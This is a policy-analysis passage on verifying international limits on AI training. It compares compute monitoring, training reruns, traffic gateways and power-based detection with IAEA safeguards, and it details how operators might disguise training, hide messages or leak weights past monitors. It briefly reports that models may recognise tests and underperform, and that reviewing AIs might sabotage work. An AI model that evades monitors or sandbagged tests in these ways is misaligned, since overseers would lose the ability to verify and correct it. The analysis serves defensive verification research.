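A state with few hidden chips could still use its declared ones for a prohibited training run. The nuclear counterpart is an enrichment plant that a state declares as a source of reactor fuel but secretly uses to make weapons-grade uranium.

### Misuse of a declared enrichment plant

Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, because an operator can pass enriched gas through the machines again or reconnect the pipes to send it through more stages. To detect this, IAEA inspectors weigh the cylinders of uranium gas that enter and leave the plant and measure the enrichment of their contents. Seals reveal whether anyone has opened a cylinder or valve between visits, and cameras record the stations where workers attach the cylinders. Inspectors also compare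 the pipework with the declared design and take swabs for uranium particles.

Two of these methods worked at Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023. During an unannounced visit, inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the IAEA. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared production only up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and by May the agency had no further questions about the particles. The inspectors had quickly caught an undeclared change, but they had not proved that Iran deliberately tried to make weapons-grade material.

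Misusing a data center is quicker than misusing an enrichment plant and leaves less evidence. Technicians at Fordow had to change pipes, whereas a data center operator can switch chips from serving users to training a model with just a software command. Computation leaves no particles for inspectors to sample, so they need measurements taken while the chips were working, or records that the operator cannot rewrite.

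An operator could run a larger job than it reported, run a different one, or train a model on chips that it says are only serving users. A small share of a large site's chips may be enough to exceed a training limit. If an operator diverted 5 percent of its 100,000 H100s and ran them at 40 percent utilization, those chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about six days.

### Two goals and six layers

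*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, divides verification into two goals. The first is to verify that declared uses of compute follow the rules. Inspectors would confirm that the operator produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims, then test whether the models, data and code have the required properties. The second is to verify that there are no undeclared uses. Inspectors would account for all the work done in known data centers and search for hidden ones.

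Inspectors at a known data center need to know whether the operator's account is true and complete. An operator could describe one training run accurately and leave out another that used the same chips at night.

Baker and his colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the system does not depend on any one layer. The layers cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

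| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a log of its own activity for confidential analysis | Each side has to trust whoever designed and made the chip |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
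| Analog sensors | Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work, then use power meters or similar sensors to check that it accounts for all the compute used | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
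| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology. The first three need a lot of research, and Baker and his colleagues expect that operators could probably get around them until it is done.

### Rerunning pieces of a declared job

Training consists of many small steps, and anyone with the right inputs can repeat a few of them. During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. It also records which data it used at each step. For every checkpoint, it sends inspectors a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

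Inspectors later pick some segments of the run at random. For each one, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint and the data, and the inspectors check the hash, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. *PoLO* (2025) gives the condition for a match as

‖Wₜ₊₁ − Θ(Wₜ, Bₜ)‖ ≤ ε

Here Wₜ is the weights at the start of the segment, Bₜ the data, Θ the declared training procedure, Wₜ₊₁ the weights the developer recorded at the end, and ε the largest difference inspectors will accept. If the developer trained on other data or added extra steps, the difference should exceed ε.

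As with missing chips, a modest random sample can expose a large violation. *SciCheck* (2026) calculates that rerunning 29 segments would catch at least 95 percent of runs in which the developer had faked a tenth of the segments. Rerunning that many took one to four seconds with the small models in its experiments. For a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided into 10,000 segments, it would take 1,000 H100s a little over a week.

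Inspectors have to rerun much more of the training to find smaller violations. If the developer used prohibited data in only ten of the 10,000 segments, inspectors would have to rerun about a quarter of the run for a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of those ten. Rerunning is therefore better suited to checking the overall size and method of a run than to finding a small amount of prohibited data.

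Saving thousands of full checkpoints also takes a lot of storage. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the storage needed by recording a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step. Their software adds each fingerprint to a signed chain, in which every record depends on the one before, and occasionally replays a randomly chosen step. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 19% longer with the checks than without them.

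Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify the small program that signs the records, although it runs on the developer's own computers. That assumption is reasonable for the system's main purpose, which is to make research papers more trustworthy, but it is much less safe if a national intelligence agency helps the developer.

Checking is also difficult because two runs of the same calculation may give slightly different results even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, and fast software does not always use the same order. *OVIG* (2026) sets its tolerance for these differences from the variation observed in practice. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also allows for rounding, and performs the comparison in a protected part of a processor. If the tolerance is too wide,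 a dishonest operator could make small undeclared changes without being detected.

Inspectors checking inference may not need any tolerance for numerical differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an inspector who knows the relevant settings can rerun modern inference software and get identical results, down to the last bit. A frontier training run would be harder to replay exactly, because thousands of chips have to combine their results at every step.

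Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace rerunning. The developer would attach a proof that it did the calculation correctly, and inspectors could check the proof without seeing the model. These proofs are currently far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

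Even a perfect match covers only the job the developer declared. Inspectors need to watch the whole data center to learn whether the same chips did anything else.

### Recording all traffic in and out

A secretly trained model is of limited use if neither the model nor its outputs can leave the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would hash all the data passing through and send inspectors only the hashes. The operator would have to store the data.

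Inspectors could later choose hashes at random and ask for the requests and answers used to compute them. The operator would deliver these to a secure facility, which would run the declared model on the same requests. If an undeclared model had produced some of the answers, those answers would not match the declared model's.

An operator might also hide messages in the technical fields attached to each packet of data or in the timing of the packets, so the gateway would overwrite those fields and send packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the fields need unpredictable values for security, and whoever chose the values could use them to send a message. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side commits to a random number before it learns the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

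Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light into two copies, would let the operator confirm that inspectors received only hashes, and let inspectors confirm that the operator had not changed those hashes.

Nobody has built the complete device, so there are no detection rates yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Information could still leak, mainly through the model's answers, because a replay that tolerates rounding differences leaves some freedom in the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). They estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay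 of inference would prevent most of this leakage. Faked hardware failures could leak about 1,000 bits a day.

The gateway would not stop secret training inside the building. It would also be useless if data could leave by another route, and a person can carry a terabyte out on a disk. Inspectors could guard against this with the IAEA's ordinary tools, almost unchanged. They could seal unused network ports, film the doors, and check the cabling against the declared plan. A secretly trained model might still produce something short and valuable, such as a few pages of text. Cankaya and colleagues leave that case to later work.

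### Recognizing training from power and telemetry

Training and inference use electricity differently. For each piece of text, inference makes one forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. When many chips train one model together, they slow down about once a second to exchange results, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls regularly. Four studies from 2026 tested whether these differences could reveal training on chips that were supposed to be doing something else.

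In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari used chips' built-in sensors to look for hidden training. They recorded nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. They then used 1,404 runs to train a classifier, a program that sorts the recordings into categories. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognize them.

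In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, so the readings did not pass through the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, including training and inference with 17 language models, and another 680 of disguised training.

In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in the power supply of a whole data center. They had no measurements from a real data center and used simulated data. Their program follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, using a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

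For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. His monitor uses recordings of the permitted work, in this case answering requests and idling, and raises an alarm when the current looks different, so it needs no examples of training.

| Study | Setting | Ordinary training | False alarms | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
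| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | 98.2 percent accuracy | 3.06 percent | 43 to 87 percent detected for the hardest unfamiliar disguises; at least 99.6 percent when several chips trained together |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97 percent accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure | At least 99 percent detected for three disguises; 48 to 88 percent for a fourth, or at least 98 percent with an added rule |
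| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96 percent detected | 1 percent of five-minute observations | The best disguise hid 73 percent of observations, but at least 87 percent of such runs were caught within a day |
| Kimpson | One H200, one small model | 100 percent detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9 percent detected for five disguises |

False alarms that look rare in a laboratory would be common in a large data center. At a rate of 3.06 percent, a single check of 100,000 chips doing permitted work would flag about 3,000. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5 percent, but it applies that rate to an occasional material balance, whereas these monitors produce a new result every few seconds or minutes. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the simulated data center would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore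 also tested a rule that combines a day's observations, which raised a false alarm on only about 0.15 percent of days.

Each place to measure has a drawback. The built-in sensors are already in every chip, but the operator's software reads them and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on tamper-resistant readings. A clamped probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard one at each chip. A data center needs far fewer meters at its main power supply, but they would measure only the combined power use of everything running inside.

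Detection was weakest for disguises missing from the classifier's training data. The range of 43 to 87 percent comes from Rahman and Tajdari's last round, in which the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. They call this a disaster scenario, but a treaty between major powers should probably treat it as the normal case, since the inspected state would have a strong incentive to steal the classifier or build its own copy.

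Disguises also slow training, which gives inspectors more time to notice it. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' study, the most effective disguises did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from each operation. In a small-scale experiment, it needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same level. A run that would have taken one month would then take about two to almost four months.

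Kimpson's approach produced the best results, but it depends entirely on the reference recordings. If inspectors left out a kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which would alert them to a problem. The monitor could miss later training if the operator had also trained during the recording session. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and then running some known training to check that it sets off the alarm. He compares the problem to warhead verification, where inspectors who identify a warhead by comparing it with a reference warhead must first be sure that the reference is genuine.

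Kimpson also tried two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One misclassified all of his permitted prompt processing, the stage at which a model reads a request, as training. The other classified most of the prompt processing correctly but missed all of one hidden training run. His experiment and theirs both used an H200, so a classifier that scores well in one laboratory may do worse in another, even on the same type of chip.

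The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of a test on a real cluster of thousands of chips. The simulated data center also leaves out training in which the chips don't work in sync, and batteries that hide swings in the chips' power use from the meter. Data centers may install such batteries for ordinary reasons, because grids cope badly with rapid swings in demand. Inspectors could then place the meter between the battery and the chips.

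These methods may show that chips are training when they should be serving users, but not how large the run is or what data it uses. In a data center with permission to train, inspectors would learn nothing from an alarm and would have to rely on rerunning. Kimpson adds that an alarm is not proof of a violation and compares it to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which starts an inquiry. The IAEA likewise treated the particles at Fordow as grounds for an inquiry.

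### How much work a power meter could miss

A power meter might seem able to do for computation what scales do for uranium, and show how much went through the plant. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well this would work against an operator trying to hide something. In their model, the energy that a meter records is

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r the energy each one takes, and E₀ the energy used for everything else. The trouble is that r varies. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, mainly because less precise numbers need less energy. The same reading could therefore mean a little expensive work or a lot of cheap work.

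Suppose inspectors can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. The range for that work narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. If the true figure is at the bottom of the range, inspectors still have to allow for the top, and the operator can spend the difference on hidden work. The most that could be hidden, as a share of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, is the smaller of two amounts:

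h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

(1 − h) × γ

The first limit comes from energy and the second from spare time on the chip. Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use, measured at 0.51 picojoules. The allowance for uncertain overhead, b, is about 0.26, and γ is 2 because the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In the worst case, h is 0.42 and both limits equal 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do at 16-bit precision in the same time.

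That figure assumes that every condition favors the operator at once. In a test, the team hid work worth 41 percent of capacity without raising the energy reading above what honest work could explain. The theoretical limit drops to 34 percent if inspectors can rerun the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, but they would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which no method ready for use can yet confirm. The limit drops to 5.9 percent if they can also assume that the hidden work resembles real language-model computation and that the chip never cools to its lowest idle power.

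Measurement at an enrichment plant is much more precise, with an expected standard deviation of 0.2 percent. Whether 5.9 percent is good enough depends on the compute threshold. The experiments used single chips, and there is no equivalent formula for a whole data center. But if the same share of the capacity of 100,000 H100s were hidden, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two days, while 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than five years. At 41 percent, 10²⁷ FLOP would take about nine months. Power meters might therefore help enforce a high limit, but they could not enforce MIRI's limit.

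### Chips with built-in verification

Power use and network traffic give only indirect evidence of what a chip has computed. The most ambitious proposal is to put a trusted processor beside each AI chip to record its work directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure holding the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", which would encrypt and sign information about the chip's work. Inspectors could then check a claim about a training run without seeing the model or the data.

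The signature depends on a secret key inside the enclosure. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the key, and the chip could no longer sign valid claims. A stricter version would also blow microscopic fuses, making the chip permanently unusable. Besides reporting, the guarantee processor could block work that broke agreed rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both building these parts into new hardware and adding them to existing hardware; the latter could cover chips already in use.

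Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that can keep code and data confidential and confirm the chip's state to an outsider. Ansari considers it suitable for limited checks on a single chip, but not yet for a full frontier training run, and concludes that use in a treaty still requires research. Given the development times he reports, chips with strong built-in safeguards would not be widespread until the early 2030s, even if serious work had begun in 2026.

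Trust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. The IAEA brings its own seals and cameras to a plant and does not depend on whoever made the centrifuges. With built-in verification, one side's companies would probably design the measuring instrument that sits in the other side's buildings. China could suspect an American chip of leaking secrets or containing an off switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. The United States would worry that Chinese engineers, given enough time and samples, could open an enclosure without triggering the sensors.

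Inspecting the hardware would not fully settle these doubts. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could hide a weakness in a third-party component, alter a few transistors in ways that are very hard to see, or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging. A software update cannot repair any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a related research problem, scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its published design.

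For an agreement between rivals, separate devices look more promising in the near term. Each side can build its own meter or hashing processor, and the two can compare results. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea with the optical splitters in their gateway. Separate devices give weaker evidence than a trustworthy chip would, but neither government has to trust the other's chip.

### What inspectors could use now

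Whistleblower channels and interviews could start first, because they need agreed rules and legal protection more than new equipment. They would work best against large violations, which involve more people.

Power meters are also available, and the method needed only two readings a second in the simulated data center. Inspectors could install meters soon to help them decide what to ask about, but should not treat the readings as proof until somebody has tested the method on a working site. The built-in sensors are useful sooner when the suspect is a customer and the owner of the chips cooperates with inspectors. A cloud company controls its own hardware and could use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to look for customers who train models while claiming to do something else. This would add to the customer checks covered by the November 2026 US rule on remote access.

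Developers could start hashing their checkpoints and training records now. None of these studies has demonstrated rerunning parts of a frontier training run, but the hashes would stop a developer from altering its records before that method is ready. Exact replay of inference is closer to practical use. The traffic gateway needs a prototype, and probes on individual chips need trials on many chips at once.

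In the meantime, an agreement could simplify the problem by keeping training and inference in separate data centers. Most sites would be permitted only to serve users, so any sign of training there would be suspicious, and inspectors could reserve compute-intensive reruns for the few sites permitted to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also explores limits on the network capacity between groups of chips, since large training runs normally need very fast connections. Inspectors could check and seal the network cables much as they check the pipework at an enrichment plant. This safeguard would weaken as developers learned to train models over slower connections, but it relies on existing equipment.

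## When permitted training yields a prohibited capability

A developer may report a training run truthfully, pass every check on its chips, and still produce a model that can do something the agreement forbids, or a harmless model that someone later adapts to do it. Chip counts and reruns would not detect either case, because the developer's declaration is accurate. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with states that lawfully acquire almost everything needed for a bomb.

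### The right to peaceful technology

Article IV of the NPT recognizes the "inalienable right" of its members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep their promise not to acquire weapons. The treaty puts no ceiling on enrichment and does not forbid separating plutonium. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities, most of it stored in Britain and France. Japan declares it all and breaks no rule by owning it. The NPT did not prohibit Iran's enrichment to 60 percent either, though this caused far more alarm because Iran's only power reactor uses fuel enriched below 5 percent. Governments that wanted a ceiling on enrichment had to negotiate one separately, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which set it at 3.67 percent.

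Analysts call this position nuclear latency. A state stays within the rules but could build a weapon fairly soon after deciding to.

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues borrow the NPT's bargain. Members would keep access to the benefits of AI, and only members could own or operate the chips that the treaty controls. They also try to rule out latency by requiring members to avoid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, as well as superintelligence itself. A developer that exceeded the training limits without authorization would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The IAEA had no such presumption when it found the particles at Fordow.

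The presumption is useful because the draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that. But it also limits "peaceful use" to whatever the treaty's technical body has approved, which is much less than Article IV gives NPT members.

### Licensing a training run

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) per token, so a developer training a 40-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens of text would need about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is just under MIRI's prohibition threshold and far above the level at which a run needs approval.

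Before training starts, the developer's government sends the technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the compute. Because the data may include medical records or trade secrets, inspectors can read it only under supervision, and the system logs what they look at. If they do not get enough access, they can refuse the run. They also agree in advance on which small changes the developer may make during training.

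An earlier version of MIRI's text gave the inspectorate 30 days to respond and treated silence as approval. The inspectorate could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice, though a government could appeal against excessive delay. The November 2025 version drops this rule and bars training until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.

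Under the newer rule, a backlog cannot let a dangerous run go ahead, but each rival gets a veto over the other's AI industry. Article IV of the draft sets no deadline for either inspector, so a government could stall a competitor's run for commercial reasons. The IAEA has no comparable power. It checks what a state does with an enrichment plant, but the state does not need its permission to build or run one.

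Once training starts, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, including the final model. If it sees "worrisome" capabilities or behavior, it can order the developer to pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The draft does not define "worrisome" and leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex. The pause order is the only step in the procedure that responds to what a model can do, so the procedure depends heavily on the quality of the tests used to decide on a pause.

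Checkpoints also create a security problem. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices off the site, but the technical body can require the developer to hand over checkpoints, each a full working copy of the model at that stage. Testing them at the developer's site would be safer. Under the earlier text, information about declared runs was to stay confidential unless the inspectorate found a violation. Under the newer one, the American and Chinese governments receive it, which helps them verify compliance but also lets each learn what the other's companies are training.

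The technical body can also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for training runs above the limit. These exceptions depend on the developer's stated purpose, but someone else may use the finished model for a different purpose.

### Three ways to misuse an approved model

The table gives rough figures for three ways to misuse the 40-billion-parameter model if it passes review. The figures assume 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, running at 40 percent utilization.

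| Misuse | Size of the task | Time needed | Step most likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on 100 million tokens of prohibited material | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 1 hour | Monitoring for hidden training, if the chips are declared |
| Distillation of 10 billion tokens of the model's answers into an existing model with 8 billion parameters | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the answers and 4.8 × 10²⁰ to train on them | About 2.3 days | Checks on the content of users' requests |
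| Copying the weights | An 80-gigabyte file | About 11 minutes over a 1-gigabit connection | Recording of outgoing traffic, or a search of people leaving |

The licensing procedure would catch none of these. The further training uses about 1/400 of the compute at which a run needs approval, and the developer could train the model on some 40 billion tokens before reaching that threshold. Lowering the threshold 400-fold would subject vast numbers of hobbyists and students to licensing.

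The best time to prevent this misuse is therefore while inspectors still have the checkpoint. They could try the further training themselves and see what the model learns to do. They could also ask the developer to remove dangerous material from the original training data, so that anyone adapting the model would have to supply it.

Distillation is a problem for the draft because generating answers does not change the model's weights and so does not count as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests running classifiers on all user prompts and model answers. AI companies already do this to detect other prohibited uses, but users may disguise their requests, and the classifiers cover only monitored chips. A customer could also split 10 billion tokens among thousands of accounts. If inspectors could later test the smaller model, they might notice that it was more capable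 than its declared training could explain.

A stolen copy is the hardest to deal with afterwards, because nothing is missing from the developer's site. According to the same paper, corporate security is likely to fail against a well-resourced state. A developer may also publish the weights, and it then loses control of them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

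Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above the proposed limit by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. The draft is meant to prevent only large modifications to these models, but a small one might be enough to remove a model's safeguards, based on the figures above.

### The dual-use objection

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the nuclear comparison fails here. A country can generate nuclear power without enriching uranium to weapons grade or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. The United States has therefore been able to make nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, with the aim of keeping them from taking those steps. AI has no such separate step, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Further training can also cheaply remove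 the safeguards a developer adds.

The claim that weapons-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose draws the line between civilian and military nuclear work a little too sharply. France reprocesses spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and Japan has built a large plant to do the same. Most of the enrichment effort also comes before uranium reaches weapons grade. By the standard formula, if the waste retains 0.3 percent uranium-235, enriching uranium to 4 percent takes about 60 percent of the effort needed to make 90 percent enriched uranium containing the same amount of uranium-235, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of that effort.

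Still, nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium has been enriched past a set limit, and nobody can make a bomb from uranium at 4 percent without enriching it further. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that depend on telling a peaceful model from a dangerous one.

This argument is weaker against limits on training. Klyman and Piliero themselves accept that governments might control who can build the most advanced models, because the chips are scarce. They consider it nearly impossible to prevent misuse once the models are built, and would prefer that states make promises about their behavior. Their examples include the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking, and the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which they think could inspire a requirement to notify other states of large training runs. Such promises would be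 easier to negotiate than a licensing system, but a state could break most of them in secret.

### Capability tests as a dividing line

If tests could establish what a model can do, an agreement could set its limits on capabilities, as Scher and colleagues would prefer, and focus less on compute.

Testing the finished model helps only partly. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test can do so, but one that fails might still succeed with better instructions, more time, extra tools or a little more training. A test therefore gives a lower limit on a model's ability, whereas an enrichment measurement gives an upper limit on what the uranium can do in its present state. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities is not currently feasible, even with further training and other methods of drawing out hidden abilities.

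The paper also cites 2026 reports by AI developers showing that models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested. Current testing methods do not reliably account for this. Unlike uranium, which cannot react to being measured, such a model might behave more cautiously or perform worse in a test than in ordinary use, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

A dispute in June 2026 exposed another weakness. The American company Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model with safeguards to stop it from performing certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around them. Testing before release had evidently left that method open.

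The US government treated the finding as a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the demonstrated ability was and whether the model should have it. If an American company and its own government cannot agree on this, American and Chinese inspectors would probably find it harder.

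Governments could publish thresholds to make it clearer which AI capabilities are prohibited. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US export rules have long set public thresholds for encryption and computing hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes similar thresholds for AI, based on abilities such as automated hacking.

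In a treaty, both sides would need to know the tests as well as the threshold. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the limit. Inspectors could reduce this risk by agreeing on a large pool of tasks and drawing some at random after training ended. That would not address models that recognize when they are being tested, or reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test.

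Capability tests are more useful as warnings than as a dividing line between permitted and prohibited training. A high score could justify a pause, but a low one should not count as clearance. Inspectors could also compare models over time. If compute and research were limited, scores should stop rising, and an unexplained jump would be a reason to investigate. These comparisons require access to the models, so they would not work on a wholly secret project.

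### Limits on research

New methods could give a permitted training run capabilities that, a few years earlier, would have required a prohibited one. The list of approved techniques in MIRI's draft is partly meant to prevent this. A group that had secretly developed a better method would want to use it on a large cluster, but large clusters would be monitored, and inspectors reading the training code could spot an unfamiliar technique.

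The early stages of such research are much harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, reports that developers could have produced around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The paper identifies no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need bigger clusters to find out which are worth using.

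Inspectors would have fairly few people to watch, perhaps tens of thousands of researchers by the paper's estimate. Its speculative estimate is that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would make the research easier to hide because AI systems are easy to copy and need no human colleagues who might talk. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

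The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research and sorts them into four groups. Within each group, it ranks them by an informal judgment of their drawbacks and benefits.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Highest-ranked | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations doing similar work | 12 | AI systems that screen code for prohibited research | Resident auditors, monitoring of employees' devices, review before publication |
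| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Monitoring of users' requests, restricting chips to approved models |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Better security for algorithms and model weights |

For covert projects, the paper relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. It suggests paying whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. For declared organizations, the paper favors automated review of code and users' requests, though somebody would have to ensure that researchers could not trick the reviewing system and that the system was not sabotaging the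 work.

Some other mechanisms would intrude heavily on researchers' lives. Inspectors could oversee software that records what employees do on their work devices, or require employees to work in secure rooms without their phones. The paper also includes lie detectors, though it acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability. It warns that governments could abuse such powers for political repression and surveillance, and that careless rules could suppress legitimate research. To limit these harms, it suggests that automated systems report only possible violations and that human reviewers step in when necessary.

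Review before publication seems a particularly poor tradeoff. It could slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it would do little to find people who were already breaking the rules, because a secret project would not submit its results. Honest researchers would face delays and possible censorship. In the United States, review would also raise serious constitutional problems, because courts rarely let the government block speech in advance. Whistleblower protections intrude far less on privacy and are aimed at exposing people who break the rules.

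The harm to science would depend mainly on which research an agreement prohibited, and the paper deliberately leaves that open. A ban on a few methods for training general-purpose models would affect far fewer people than a ban on most of machine learning.

### American controls on release in 2026

US controls in 2026 applied mainly to finished models. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The head of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

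Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that it was not meant to require licenses for developing or releasing models, and Just Security notes that it invoked no law that would have allowed the government to require them.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council notes that export controls on AI normally target a particular use, such as developing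 a weapon, whereas this directive covered the models as a whole.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and only approved American organizations could use Mythos 5. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for approval before a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, despite the wording of the executive order.

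If so, the American review is a license to release a model, whereas MIRI's license would be required to train one. By the time the American review begins, a model with the dangerous capability may already exist, and someone could steal its weights. The June directive removed the models from public use but did not require Anthropic to delete their weights or stop training others. The promised coordination on future models might go further, but the government negotiated it in private.

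A few measures do cover training, but none requires developers to get permission first. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October. The guidance advises developers to assess the risks before starting a training run, and to start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied.

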